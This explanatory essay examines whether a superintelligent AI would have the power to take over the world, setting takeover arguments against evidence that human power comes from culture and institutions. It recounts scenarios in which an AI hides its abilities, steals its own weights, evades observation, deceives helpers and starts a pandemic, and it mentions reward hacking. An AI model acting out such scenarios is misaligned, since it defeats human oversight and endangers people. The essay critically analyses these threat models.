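# Would a superintelligent AI be godlike? The disputed step from intelligence to power

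## What critics mean by a godlike AI, and where the assumption enters

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of thought. Several large AI companies say they are trying to build one. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human goals would take control of the world and might well kill everyone.

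That argument includes a step from "smarter than any human" to "able to overpower humanity", which gets less attention than the rest. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that this step is the weakest part of the case. It observes that people outside the AI industry mostly dispute whether superintelligence is coming soon, while people inside it mostly dispute whether engineers can give it decent goals. Kelly (2017) complained in WIRED that the takeover scenario rests on assumptions without evidence, and the online essay *The Power of Intelligence* opens by remarking that people often assume, without saying so, that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. Critics use "godlike" to describe the AI they think their opponents are imagining. These critics aren't necessarily sceptical about AI in general. Dean Ball,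 a former White House staffer, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025 that superintelligence is probably less than twenty years away, but he doubted that it would be a god.

### The vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary comes from one book by an Oxford philosopher. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. The simplest case is a software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of thinking in a working day.

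A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present organisation. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the ability of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom says its intelligence would be at least as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He thinks the forms of superintelligence are roughly equivalent in the long run, because a system of any one form could develop the technology to build the others.

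The inhabitants of MegaEarth are ordinary people, none of them cleverer than Einstein, so in Bostrom's usage a big enough society of human-level minds already counts as a superintelligence. Other writers define the term differently. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes two descriptions from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known recent statement of the takeover argument. In one description, artificial superintelligence exceeds every human at almost every mental task. In the other, it is "smarter than humanity collectively". The second is a much higher standard, because a system could beat every chemist and every lawyer at their own work and still get less done than the billions of people who together keep the power stations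 running. Anyone who starts from the collective description has already assumed much of the step from intelligence to power.

Misalignment is behaviour contrary to what a system's designers intended. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe two ways training can produce it, with examples that involve neither malice nor power. Designers may reward the wrong thing. One team rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. A system may also pick up a habit that helped in training but doesn't help elsewhere. One that learned to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters also learned to collect shields, and it kept collecting them in places that had no monsters.

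Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, and slow if it takes many years or decades. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, in technology or anything else, large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A holder who used the advantage to shut out every rival would create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom allows that a singleton need not be a machine and could be a democracy, a tyranny, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves.

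### Four claims under one word

People use "godlike", or language close to it, for at least four different claims.

1. Near-omnipotence: the AI can know or do almost anything. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came near to this with the phrase "something approaching absolute power", which *Superintelligence FAQ* repeats. An AI of this grade might read the laws of physics off a moment of video.
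2. Victory from a weak start: the AI can defeat all of organised humanity, although it begins with little money, few allies and no legal standing. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about such a system, which they name Sable. It steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), runs that copy where nobody is watching, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic.
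3. All-round superiority: the AI beats the best human at every mental task. Picture a service that diagnoses better than any doctor and drafts better than any lawyer, on a server that its owner can switch off.
4. Numbers: very many systems of about human level have ordinary access to the world. Picture a hundred million competent digital clerks and programmers, with email accounts and spending limits, inside firms that can no longer run without them.

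An AI that surpassed humans at everything would not necessarily defeat them if it started with little power. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review broadly sympathetic to Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that most people who disagree with them are picturing a much better ChatGPT, superb at answering questions and without long-term aims of its own, rather than a hostile machine that humans outwit. Even in the story of Sable, the AI becomes skilled well before it becomes powerful. As Kraus recounts it, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by the time its training ends, but it still has to steal its weights and get into laboratories before it can start a pandemic.

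The argument from numbers doesn't require AIs to be more capable than humans. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as large as ours and growing fast, who set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks this should worry us, and so should a comparable population of disembodied AIs. Bales and colleagues distinguish "supercapability" from "supernumerosity". They add another route, in which people hand power to AI systems because the systems are useful, as when a military lets AI control its drones.

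A takeover argument may therefore need only the claim that an AI could win from a weak starting position, or only the claim that there would be many AIs. Refuting near-omnipotence refutes neither claim, as defenders point out. One suggestion in the discussion under *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* is that a single system combining every extreme human skill would be enough. But once defenders drop omnipotence, they need to explain how much ability is enough and against what opposition.

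### The standard argument and its five premises

The argument for takeover goes roughly like this. People build AI systems that are far more capable than any human and that pursue goals, some of which are misaligned. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more with more resources and less interference. In an example from Bales and colleagues, even a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to buy computers and hire research assistants. So misaligned systems seek power. Because they are so much more intelligent than their opponents, they get it, and humans lose control of the future.

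The disputed step is the "because". Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out two versions of it before she turns to the gaps. On the rapid version, the AI destroys humanity quickly with new technology or brilliant scheming, or improves itself until it can. On the gradual version, power and resources simply flow towards the more intelligent party until humans have little left. Spelled out in full, the step rests on five premises:

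1. Individual intelligence is why humans dominate other species.
2. A system smarter than any person can match what organised humanity does.
3. Intelligence outweighs a lack of money, allies and legal standing.
4. The system can get what it needs to know mostly by thinking.
5. The system gets so far ahead that no rival can check it.

Our dominance over animals is the only precedent for intelligence leading to power. Comparing an AI with organised humanity extends that precedent from a contest between brains to a contest between one mind and a civilisation. The AI also faces practical obstacles. It starts out poor, it lacks information that may only come from experiments nobody has run, and other people have AI systems too.

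These premises can fail separately. Someone can consistently think that intelligence explains the gorilla's predicament and deny that anybody can skip the laboratory work. Some kinds of takeover also depend on the premises less than others. Sable's takeover requires all of them. A hundred million digital employees hardly need the premise about poverty, since their employers have already given them budgets and passwords, and they needn't skip the laboratory work because they can run experiments like everyone else. But they would have to cooperate with one another against their employers, a condition that Bales and colleagues attach to the argument from numbers.

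### The passages critics quote

Critics who accuse the other side of believing in near-omnipotence can point to a passage in a short story Yudkowsky published online in 2008, which the blogger titotal quotes and investigates. It describes a "Bayesian superintelligence", one that revises its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, watching a falling apple through a webcam. The superintelligence would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, which takes about a tenth of a second at ordinary video speed. It might do so from the first frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bends.

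Despite its reputation, Yudkowsky's claim is only that the machine would hold relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's mechanics, not that it would know relativity is true. He argues that the physics of our universe is not very complicated in an absolute sense, and that mathematicians had worked out the geometry before Einstein used it. He also argues that the theoretical limit on learning from data is far above the rate human scientists achieve. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so thirty perfectly chosen bits would pick out one hypothesis from a billion.

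The argument so far concerns an ideal reasoner and sets an upper limit on what is mathematically possible. Yudkowsky goes from that limit to a claim about what a superintelligence with a webcam "would" do. If this literature contains an unargued assumption, it may well be in that step.

The more recent passages concern biology, and they matter more because the takeover stories depend on biology. Understanding AI quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that the challenge in custom-designed biological technology lies less in making the tools than in understanding the design language, DNA and RNA. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", after which it could design genomes for its own life forms. They point out that trees are "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood", and conclude that any mind with a deep enough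 grasp of biochemistry could build self-replicating factories for its own purposes.

The tree shows that the laws of physics allow self-replicating factories, so a critic who calls the idea impossible is wrong. But it doesn't support the one-week figure, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call a wild guess. The speed of the AI's rise depends on a figure about that short, because if the secrets of DNA took thirty years of laboratory work to crack, people would have that long to notice.

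### What defenders do argue

Bostrom is harder to accuse of merely assuming that intelligence leads to power, because he spends a chapter on whether a digital superintelligence could take over the world if it wanted to.

Bostrom begins by comparing humans with other animals. Human brains have a slightly larger set of faculties, which let people pass on culture more efficiently. Knowledge and technology accumulated over the generations, and now the gorillas' future depends more on us than on them. He infers that it is "plausible" that anything much more intelligent than us would be "potentially extremely powerful". His argument already includes accumulated culture, which some critics say is the source of human power. They disagree with him about how much of that power is due to the brain that made the accumulation possible.

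Next he tries to say what the intelligence would be good for. He is scornful of test scores, since learning that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 would give us no idea what it could do. He instead lists six tasks that matter for gaining power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. He gives a use for each. Hacking, for instance, brings in stolen money and computers, and manipulation brings in human helpers. A system that does well enough at one of these tasks has what he calls a superpower, and a full-blown superintelligence would have all six.

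The assumption enters Bostrom's version at this last step. He defines a superpower by its results and then assumes that a superintelligence would achieve them. Whether the tasks allow those results is a separate question, which depends on headroom, or how far performance can rise above the best human level before it reaches a limit. Hacking may have plenty of headroom, while persuasion may have less if people can only be persuaded so far. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines the general question of how much more capable than humans AIs could become and, separately, how much time and how many resources that would take.

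Bostrom also describes a scenario in which programmers build an AI that can improve its own intelligence. It becomes better at AI design than they are and improves rapidly. Then it hides its abilities, acquires money and helpers, and strikes once it no longer needs secrecy. For the middle part, he borrows a plan from Yudkowsky in which the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that synthesises to order, and gets somebody to mix the vials that arrive by post, through payment or deception. It would probably need only one such helper. The contents of the vials then assemble into a primitive machine for making better machines. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands", he writes. He warns readers against fixating on the details, which is reasonable because a smarter system could presumably improve on his plan. But that defence works only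 if some good plan exists, and although a made-up scenario can suggest that one does, it can't establish it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue for the step, in the chapter "We'd Lose" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's companion page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists the objections the chapter addresses, including that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. Kraus reports their main arguments. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and software can copy itself in minutes. Bostrom's figures, given in the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, make the components of digital minds ten million times faster than neurons. On experiments, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the system would rely on simulation, extract all it could from existing observations, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. This argument addresses the laboratory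 bottleneck better than the guess about a week does.

They also compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The regiment would certainly lose, because the modern army has two more centuries of industry behind it, not because its soldiers have better brains. The comparison shows that a large technological lead wins wars, but leaves open whether intelligence alone could produce that lead. The Argument instead compares the conflict to one between parents and small children, who are astonished when a parent works out who used the superglue from the glue on their hands. Planning against someone far better informed is indeed hopeless. But parents also own the house and control the money, while a newly built AI would be in the opposite position.

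Bostrom's takeover scenario is set in a world where the superintelligence "has as yet no peers", and he says that an agent's power to shape the future depends on its abilities relative to those of its opponents. He also argues that humanity, with its present intelligence and technology, could find a path to settling much of the reachable universe if it were united, patient and alert to existential risks. If so, the superintelligence's power in his scenario depends heavily on the absence of opposition, and a case for takeover has to explain why there would be none.

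Bostrom explains this with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. In six strategic technology races of the twentieth century, including those for the fission bomb, the satellite launcher and the intercontinental missile, the runner-up was one to 60 months behind the leader. Imitation helps followers catch up, but Bostrom thinks it can stop helping if the gap is big enough, much as a cyclist who drops too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company does, because it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach.

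A technological lead brings dominance only if its holder exploits it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to rule the world. Bostrom attributes this kind of restraint to factors such as aversion to risk, fear of betrayal by fellow conspirators and the terrible harm a war would do. He argues that a single unified AI with enough technological superiority might not be restrained by any of them.

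Suppose that going from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, and that one project starts six months before the next. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover point, where the system's own work begins to drive its improvement, and then progresses much faster for the last three. The leader finishes in month twelve, but the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen. For three months, the leader has a strong superintelligence while the follower's progress has yet to speed up. Bostrom thinks that would be enough to disable the competition for good. His example depends on the acceleration after the crossover, because with steady progress and the same six-month lead, the follower would be halfway to superintelligence when the leader arrived.

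## Why human power comes from organised groups more than from individual genius

The first premise of the takeover argument is that humans dominate other species because of the intelligence of individual people. Grace thinks this is mostly wrong, and she uses two imaginary people to make her case.

### Alice and Bob

Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across an ocean and look up almost any fact he wants to know. Bob is far more powerful than Alice despite being less intelligent, which suggests that individual intelligence is not the main source of power.

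Grace says that Bob's power does come largely from intelligence, but very little of it is his own. Most of it belonged to Alice and everyone who lived between them. People share their discoveries, so knowledge accumulates over generations. Bob's contemporaries also coordinate far better than Alice's. Alice can hope at most for an occasional meeting of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks and the internet. Grace accepts that these could also be credited to clever inventors, but they would still be other people's inventions rather than Bob's.

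Grace also doubts that Alice would leave Bob far behind if she had been born in his century. Today's geniuses live much as their neighbours do. Grace thinks one person's work adds almost nothing to technology, and earns them a small share of the things society already knows how to make. Somebody twice as clever as any other human would get a larger share, but they wouldn't get a phone twice as good, because nobody makes one.

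She then applies this to AI. A system exactly as intelligent as one human, with nothing else to draw on, should do about as well as Alice. A somewhat smarter system with full access to modern society might make substantial progress on one research project. Takeover stories require much more, since in many of them the system has better weapons than whole societies can build. If a hundred thousand people need several years to make a powerful new weapon, Grace says, then anyone who expects a somewhat superhuman system to outdo them is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

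How geniuses live is a poor measure of what they can do, though. A mathematician who proves a great theorem lives much like the neighbours, because mathematicians publish their theorems and other people get most of the benefit. Grace expects AI systems to add to a shared stock of technology in the same way. An ordinary household sells its labour and doesn't try to build up a rival stock, and she sees no reason for a moderately superhuman AI to behave differently. That is plausible for most systems, but one that wanted to seize power would have a strong reason to keep its best ideas secret.

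Alice is also a poor stand-in for an AI because, as Grace grants, an AI can read. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from humanity's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating (many copies of one system might work together, for instance). This could put them in a stronger position than the story about individual intelligence suggests. Her reservation is that an AI can't read knowledge that nobody has written down. The owner of a factory benefits from all the thought that went into building it but may be unable to explain any of it, and someone reading on the internet would learn even less.

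The case of Alice and Bob shows that we can't judge an AI's power by its problem-solving ability alone, though it doesn't show that an AI would be weak. Much depends on how much of the human inheritance the system can acquire and use.

### The same brains in different circumstances

David Chapman writes in his web book *Better without AI*, quoted by a participant in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a serious difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. He thinks the Industrial Revolution, which increased human power enormously, almost certainly didn't come from an increase in innate intelligence.

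The comparison with chimpanzees is too strong. Another participant in the discussion objects that the earliest anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking, grinding and other ways of preparing food that they learned from one another. People also crossed the sea to Australia tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, which no chimpanzee could do. Chapman's point about the Industrial Revolution is much harder to dispute. The inherited human brain barely changed between 1750 and 1950, yet people went from sailing ships to jet aircraft and atomic bombs.

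Differences in brains must be part of why humans keep chimpanzees in zoos and never the reverse, but they explain almost nothing about why people in 1950 could do so much that people in 1750 couldn't. An AI attempting a takeover would face people who have a few centuries of industry as well as human brains. An argument that relies only on the comparison with chimpanzees therefore leaves out most of what the AI would have to overcome.

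The anthropologist Joseph Henrich looks for cases in which people have normal human brains but lack the cultural knowledge they need. His book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which Grace cites as the standard reference for the view without having read it, describes several groups of stranded European explorers. Sir John Franklin's expedition sailed into the Canadian Arctic in 1845 with 129 men and two well-equipped ships. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all the men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. The Inuit knew how to hunt seals through breathing holes in the ice, make clothing warm enough for the winter, and get drinkable water from sea ice. The sailors were desperate and had well over a year to work these things out, but they didn't learn enough to survive.

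Franklin's case is imperfect evidence, because many of the men were probably ill and a hundred people arriving at once are much harder to feed than a few scattered families. The deaths of Robert Burke and William Wills in the Australian interior in 1861 are better evidence. They had run out of supplies at Cooper Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills were intelligent men who had watched other people eat nardoo, and they found the fern, ground it up and ate it in quantity. But they had not learned the whole method of preparation, which removes or disables a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and they wasted away despite eating plenty. John King, the third man in their party, went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

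Henrich also describes groups that lost technology they once had. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people who knew the most. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or good bows, and they went without them for about forty years, until another group of Inuit arrived and taught them. The survivors were as intelligent as before, and they even knew that kayaks were possible, which is often the hardest part of an invention.

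A defender of the takeover argument can reply that a superintelligence would have worked out how to prepare the nardoo, and perhaps it would. The cases involve people of ordinary ability, so they don't show how far a much better mind would get in the same situation. But they do undermine the idea that individual intelligence accounts for the power humans ordinarily have.

### Toddlers against apes

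*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) experimentally tested two explanations of what separates human minds from those of other apes. If humans simply have more general intelligence, small children should beat apes at everything by roughly the same margin. If humans instead specialise in learning from other people, there should be an age at which children are well ahead of apes on social tasks and about level with them on the rest.

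Researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as the experimenter moved cups around, picking the larger of two quantities, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following a pointing gesture, and working out what an adult had been trying and failing to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

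On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes 33% to 36%. Although the children and chimpanzees had similar overall scores on the physical tasks, the chimpanzees were better at using a tool and adding quantities, while the children were better at judging causes before they acted.

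This experiment has drawn a lot of criticism, although it seems to clearly support the social explanation. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, include it in a list of studies that they argue confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing. Unlike most captive apes, the children had spent their whole lives with people who point at things. The children were also two and a half, while the apes were between three and 21. In an earlier pointing experiment, two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children, but the researchers averaged their scores with those of the other apes.

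A more important problem here is that the physical half of the battery may not detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, ran the same tasks with 13 macaques and five baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the great apes overall, and chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial understanding and tool use. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. Either general intelligence varies remarkably little between ravens, monkeys and apes, or these tasks are too easy to pick up the differences, in which case a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence about their general intelligence.

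By adulthood, humans are far better than any chimpanzee at physical reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this to the social skills, which allow children to absorb what their group knows. Someone who believes in general intelligence can attribute it instead to a brain that is still developing at two and a half. Tests at a single age can't show which explanation is right. The safest reading is that young humans are unusually good at learning from other humans, though probably by a smaller margin than 74 to 35.

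### Are there clever groups?

If power comes from groups, it helps to know what makes a group perform well. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor, general intelligence, which typically accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups have a similar factor.

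In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and one factor accounted for 43% of the variation. The team then had each group play draughts against a computer. A group's score on the factor predicted how well it played, with a correlation of 0.52. The average intelligence of its members predicted very little (0.18, not statistically significant), and the intelligence of its most intelligent member predicted even less.

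The second study gave 152 groups of two to five people an architectural design problem and found similar results. Among 63 people who did the problem alone, intelligence and performance had a correlation of 0.33. For groups, the correlation between members' average intelligence and performance was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Overall, groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse when a few people did most of the talking.

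The evidence for this group factor has not held up well enough for critics of the premise to use it as a laboratory demonstration that putting a genius on the team doesn't help much. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled eight samples with 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the group factor and later performance, half the original figure. Most of the studies had not controlled for the intelligence of individual members. Woolley and her collaborators had succeeded each time they tried to reproduce the factor, while all attempts by independent researchers had partly or completely failed.

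*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), to which Woolley contributed, is the largest analysis in favour of a general factor of collective intelligence. It covers 22 studies and 1,356 groups, strongly supports the factor, and finds that how a group collaborates is the best predictor, followed by individual skill. But as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams*, it draws only on studies that used one online test battery from MIT, and it leaves out published work that mostly reached different conclusions. They also describe studies by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. In Rowe and colleagues' own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one, and both individual and collective scores predicted students' marks for group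 assignments. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, also used data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups, and found that three components, memory, attention and reasoning, underlie the general factor.

How people work together and how clever they are probably both matter, but nobody knows how much each contributes. The groups studied were two to six strangers and students working for an afternoon. We can't learn much from a game of draughts about Bob's advantage over Alice, which comes from billions of people over thousands of years, most of whom never met.

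### The Manhattan Project in person-years

Grace uses the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as an example of a group of a more relevant size. She says it took a hundred thousand people several years. She points out that it took this long even though John von Neumann, a mathematician whose colleagues found him almost frighteningly clever, worked on it.

If "several years" means three, the project took roughly 100,000 × 3 = 300,000 person-years of work. Replacing one ordinary worker with a scientist who does the work of ten would give the project the equivalent of 100,009 workers, and it would finish about two and a half hours early. With a scientist who does the work of 1,000, it would finish eleven days early. To halve the project's length, the scientist would have to do the work of about 100,000 people. To do the whole project alone in a four-hour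 afternoon, they would have to do the work of 150 million, assuming that a person-year is 2,000 hours.

The arithmetic is correct, but it greatly understates the value of a genius because it treats work on a bomb like digging a trench, where any worker's hour can replace any other's. In research, everyone may be waiting for a few people. If the whole project were stuck on a design problem that ten specialists needed a year to solve, adding a scientist worth ten of them would cut the delay to six months, assuming their efforts simply add up. That would save half a year for 100,000 people, compared with the two and a half hours saved in the first calculation.

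Something like this happened in 1944, when physicists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. They needed to use explosives to crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, and von Neumann, an expert on shock waves, was one of the few people who could help with the design. But most of the workforce was elsewhere, building and running the enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced the uranium and plutonium, without which even a perfect design would have been useless. Grace suspects that without a few particular people the project might have taken twice as many person-years, though she thinks the most likely candidates were the people running it.

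She also gives an example in which adding more people doesn't help. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but no individual can solve a ten, then humanity as a whole can't solve a ten either, however many mathematicians it employs. The first AI to solve a ten would be only slightly better than the best human, but by that measure it would have surpassed all of human society.

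What an AI would need for a takeover depends largely on the tasks involved. If they are mostly work that tens of people could do, the system may need only a small lead over the best humans. It would need a workforce, or machines that can replace one, if the main task is building industrial plants. A realistic plan would presumably involve both kinds of work and could go no faster than the slowest part.

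### Kasparov against the World

In a famous 1999 chess game, a lone expert did beat the crowd. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, choosing each move by vote. Four young players, including fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, recommended moves to them. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

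Many chess problems are too hard for most players. If nobody in the crowd can see the winning move, adding another thousand people who can't see it doesn't help, and if only Krush can see it, the rest can still outvote her. Voting one move at a time also makes it hard to stick to a plan, because the majority can pick a move from one plan and follow it with a move from another.

The World was rather disorganised, but it still played far better than its average member could have. Its strongest players posted their analysis on a public forum, other people checked it, and many voters followed the advice. Sharing knowledge this way let the group give Kasparov, the world champion, serious trouble. He said afterwards that he had put more effort into the game than into any other in his career, and admitted that he had read the forum while playing.

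Chess also favours intelligence about as much as any contest could. Both sides start with the same pieces, both can see the whole board, and neither can call for reinforcements. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* complains that people who worry about AI are too quick to cite games like chess and Go, when most real interactions are repeated and can benefit both sides. The game against the World is good evidence that a superior mind can beat many inferior ones at a contest of pure thought, but the dispute is over whether a fight for control of the world would be such a contest.

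### How institutions let limited minds act together

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, explain why organisation matters in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (May 2026). They start from Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI research and the modern study of organisations. Simon argued that the world is far too complicated for any individual to understand, so people settle for good-enough solutions and build institutions that make up for some of what each person lacks.

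These institutions work by discarding information. Farrell and Shalizi call the result a coarse-graining, a summary of something complicated that keeps the parts people need in order to act. Even macaques make one by exchanging signals of submission. The troop gets a rough shared idea of who would beat whom, and no monkey has to remember every fight. Gossip serves the same purpose in a village, but people in a society of millions need summaries that work between strangers.

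Nobody involved understands the whole of a market, bureaucracy or democracy, but each lets people coordinate anyway. When the price of flour rises, a baker can use less of it without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a port strike. Forms, categories and statistics let an official in the capital deal with a million households that the official will never visit. Politicians and voters can use elections and opinion surveys to learn roughly what everybody else wants. The economic historian Brad DeLong says such arrangements turn people into an "anthology intelligence".

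The summaries leave things out, sometimes with terrible results. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the size of the harvest. The central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The harm was smaller in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few standard grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with bad until the mixture only just qualified for the better grade, at the farmers' expense. So collective intelligence isn't reliable, and organised humanity can act very stupidly, which qualifies the claim that it would be a formidable opponent.

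Someone who believes in the takeover argument could reply to Simon that if institutions exist to make up for the limits of individual minds, a mind with far wider limits should need them less. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier made roughly this argument about government in 2025, when they proposed that a single vast AI system might do the work of a bureaucracy without its bottlenecks. Farrell and Shalizi disagree. Much of an official's work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. The American relief agencies of the 1930s, for example, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. Greater processing power can't resolve that disagreement, because it is political and has no correct answer.

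That is a good objection to replacing a civil service with a computer. It is less reassuring about a hostile AI, which would have its own goals and no need to reconcile other people's. Farrell and Shalizi would reject that premise, since they think it is a mistake to see large AI models as developing into self-motivated agents. To them a language model is another social technology, which connects its users with the people who wrote the text it learned from. But their account of markets and bureaucracies doesn't depend on that view, so one can accept the account and still worry about AI agents.

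Large organisations don't know everything that is in their own records. Papers in a field office in Nebraska might be valuable to someone who could combine them with data from Florida and Washington, but usually nobody can. Farrell and Shalizi also concede to the other side that language models can go a remarkable way towards joining up such material if somebody has made it machine-readable, though they think the combined version will have gaps of its own.

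### Culture needs brains that can sustain it

The main reply to all this is that something about individual human minds had to come before culture. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to develop technology since the two lineages split about six million years ago. They live in groups, use tools and learn some things from each other, but they have never built up anything like human technology. A chimpanzee that grew up in a village of bronze-workers, with every tool and teacher available, would not learn to make bronze. In Bostrom's version of the argument, slightly better brains already came first, leading to culture and then to power.

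In the psychologist Michael Tomasello's early experiments, children copied a demonstrator's method, while chimpanzees noted the result and tried to get it in their own way. Later research has forced him to soften the claim that the two species learn differently in this way, but Tomasello (2018) maintains that it mostly holds. He thinks this difference explains why chimpanzee culture is fragile, while human culture can build up over generations. Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species* describes the reasoning that led him to this view. Complex tools, language, mathematics and elaborate institutions all appeared in too short a stretch of evolution for selection on physical traits alone to explain them.

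Simple arithmetic shows how a small mental change could have such large effects. Suppose that each generation invents 10 useful techniques and passes on a fixed fraction *f* of all the techniques it knows. The stock grows until losses cancel out inventions, which happens at 10/(1 − *f*) techniques. If people pass on half of what they know, the group never gets beyond 20. At 90% the limit is 100, at 99% it is 1,000, and at 99.9% it is 10,000. All four groups are equally inventive and differ only in how well they copy. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% might be hard to detect in any one person. The model is very simplified, but it also fits the Greenland Inuit, whose *f* dropped sharply when the people who knew how to build kayaks died.

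Culture and brain size probably also reinforced each other. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises Henrich's argument: people who processed their food could manage with smaller stomachs and support bigger brains, bigger brains allowed more culture, and more culture made big brains more useful. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) found a hint of the same process in other apes. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, and in zoos, where both species live under similar conditions, they were better at solving problems. We would expect this if generations of learning from others had also improved the ability to think alone, though comparing two species can't rule out other explanations.

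If this is right, individual ability let people accumulate culture, which made them powerful, so intelligence and culture are not rival explanations of human power. Defenders of the takeover argument can accept everything that Grace and Chapman say about Bob and the Industrial Revolution, and still argue that because a small change in minds once made all of it possible, another change might make something just as large possible.

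The word "might" matters because there is only one past example. The person who started the forum discussion points out that leopards kill chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are surely cleverer. Nothing in nature suggests that the smarter animal generally takes over. The record shows one threshold, between species that accumulate knowledge and species that hardly do, and humans have already crossed it. One participant concludes that no second gap of that kind is possible, because a species either accumulates culture or it doesn't, and an AI could only do so faster.

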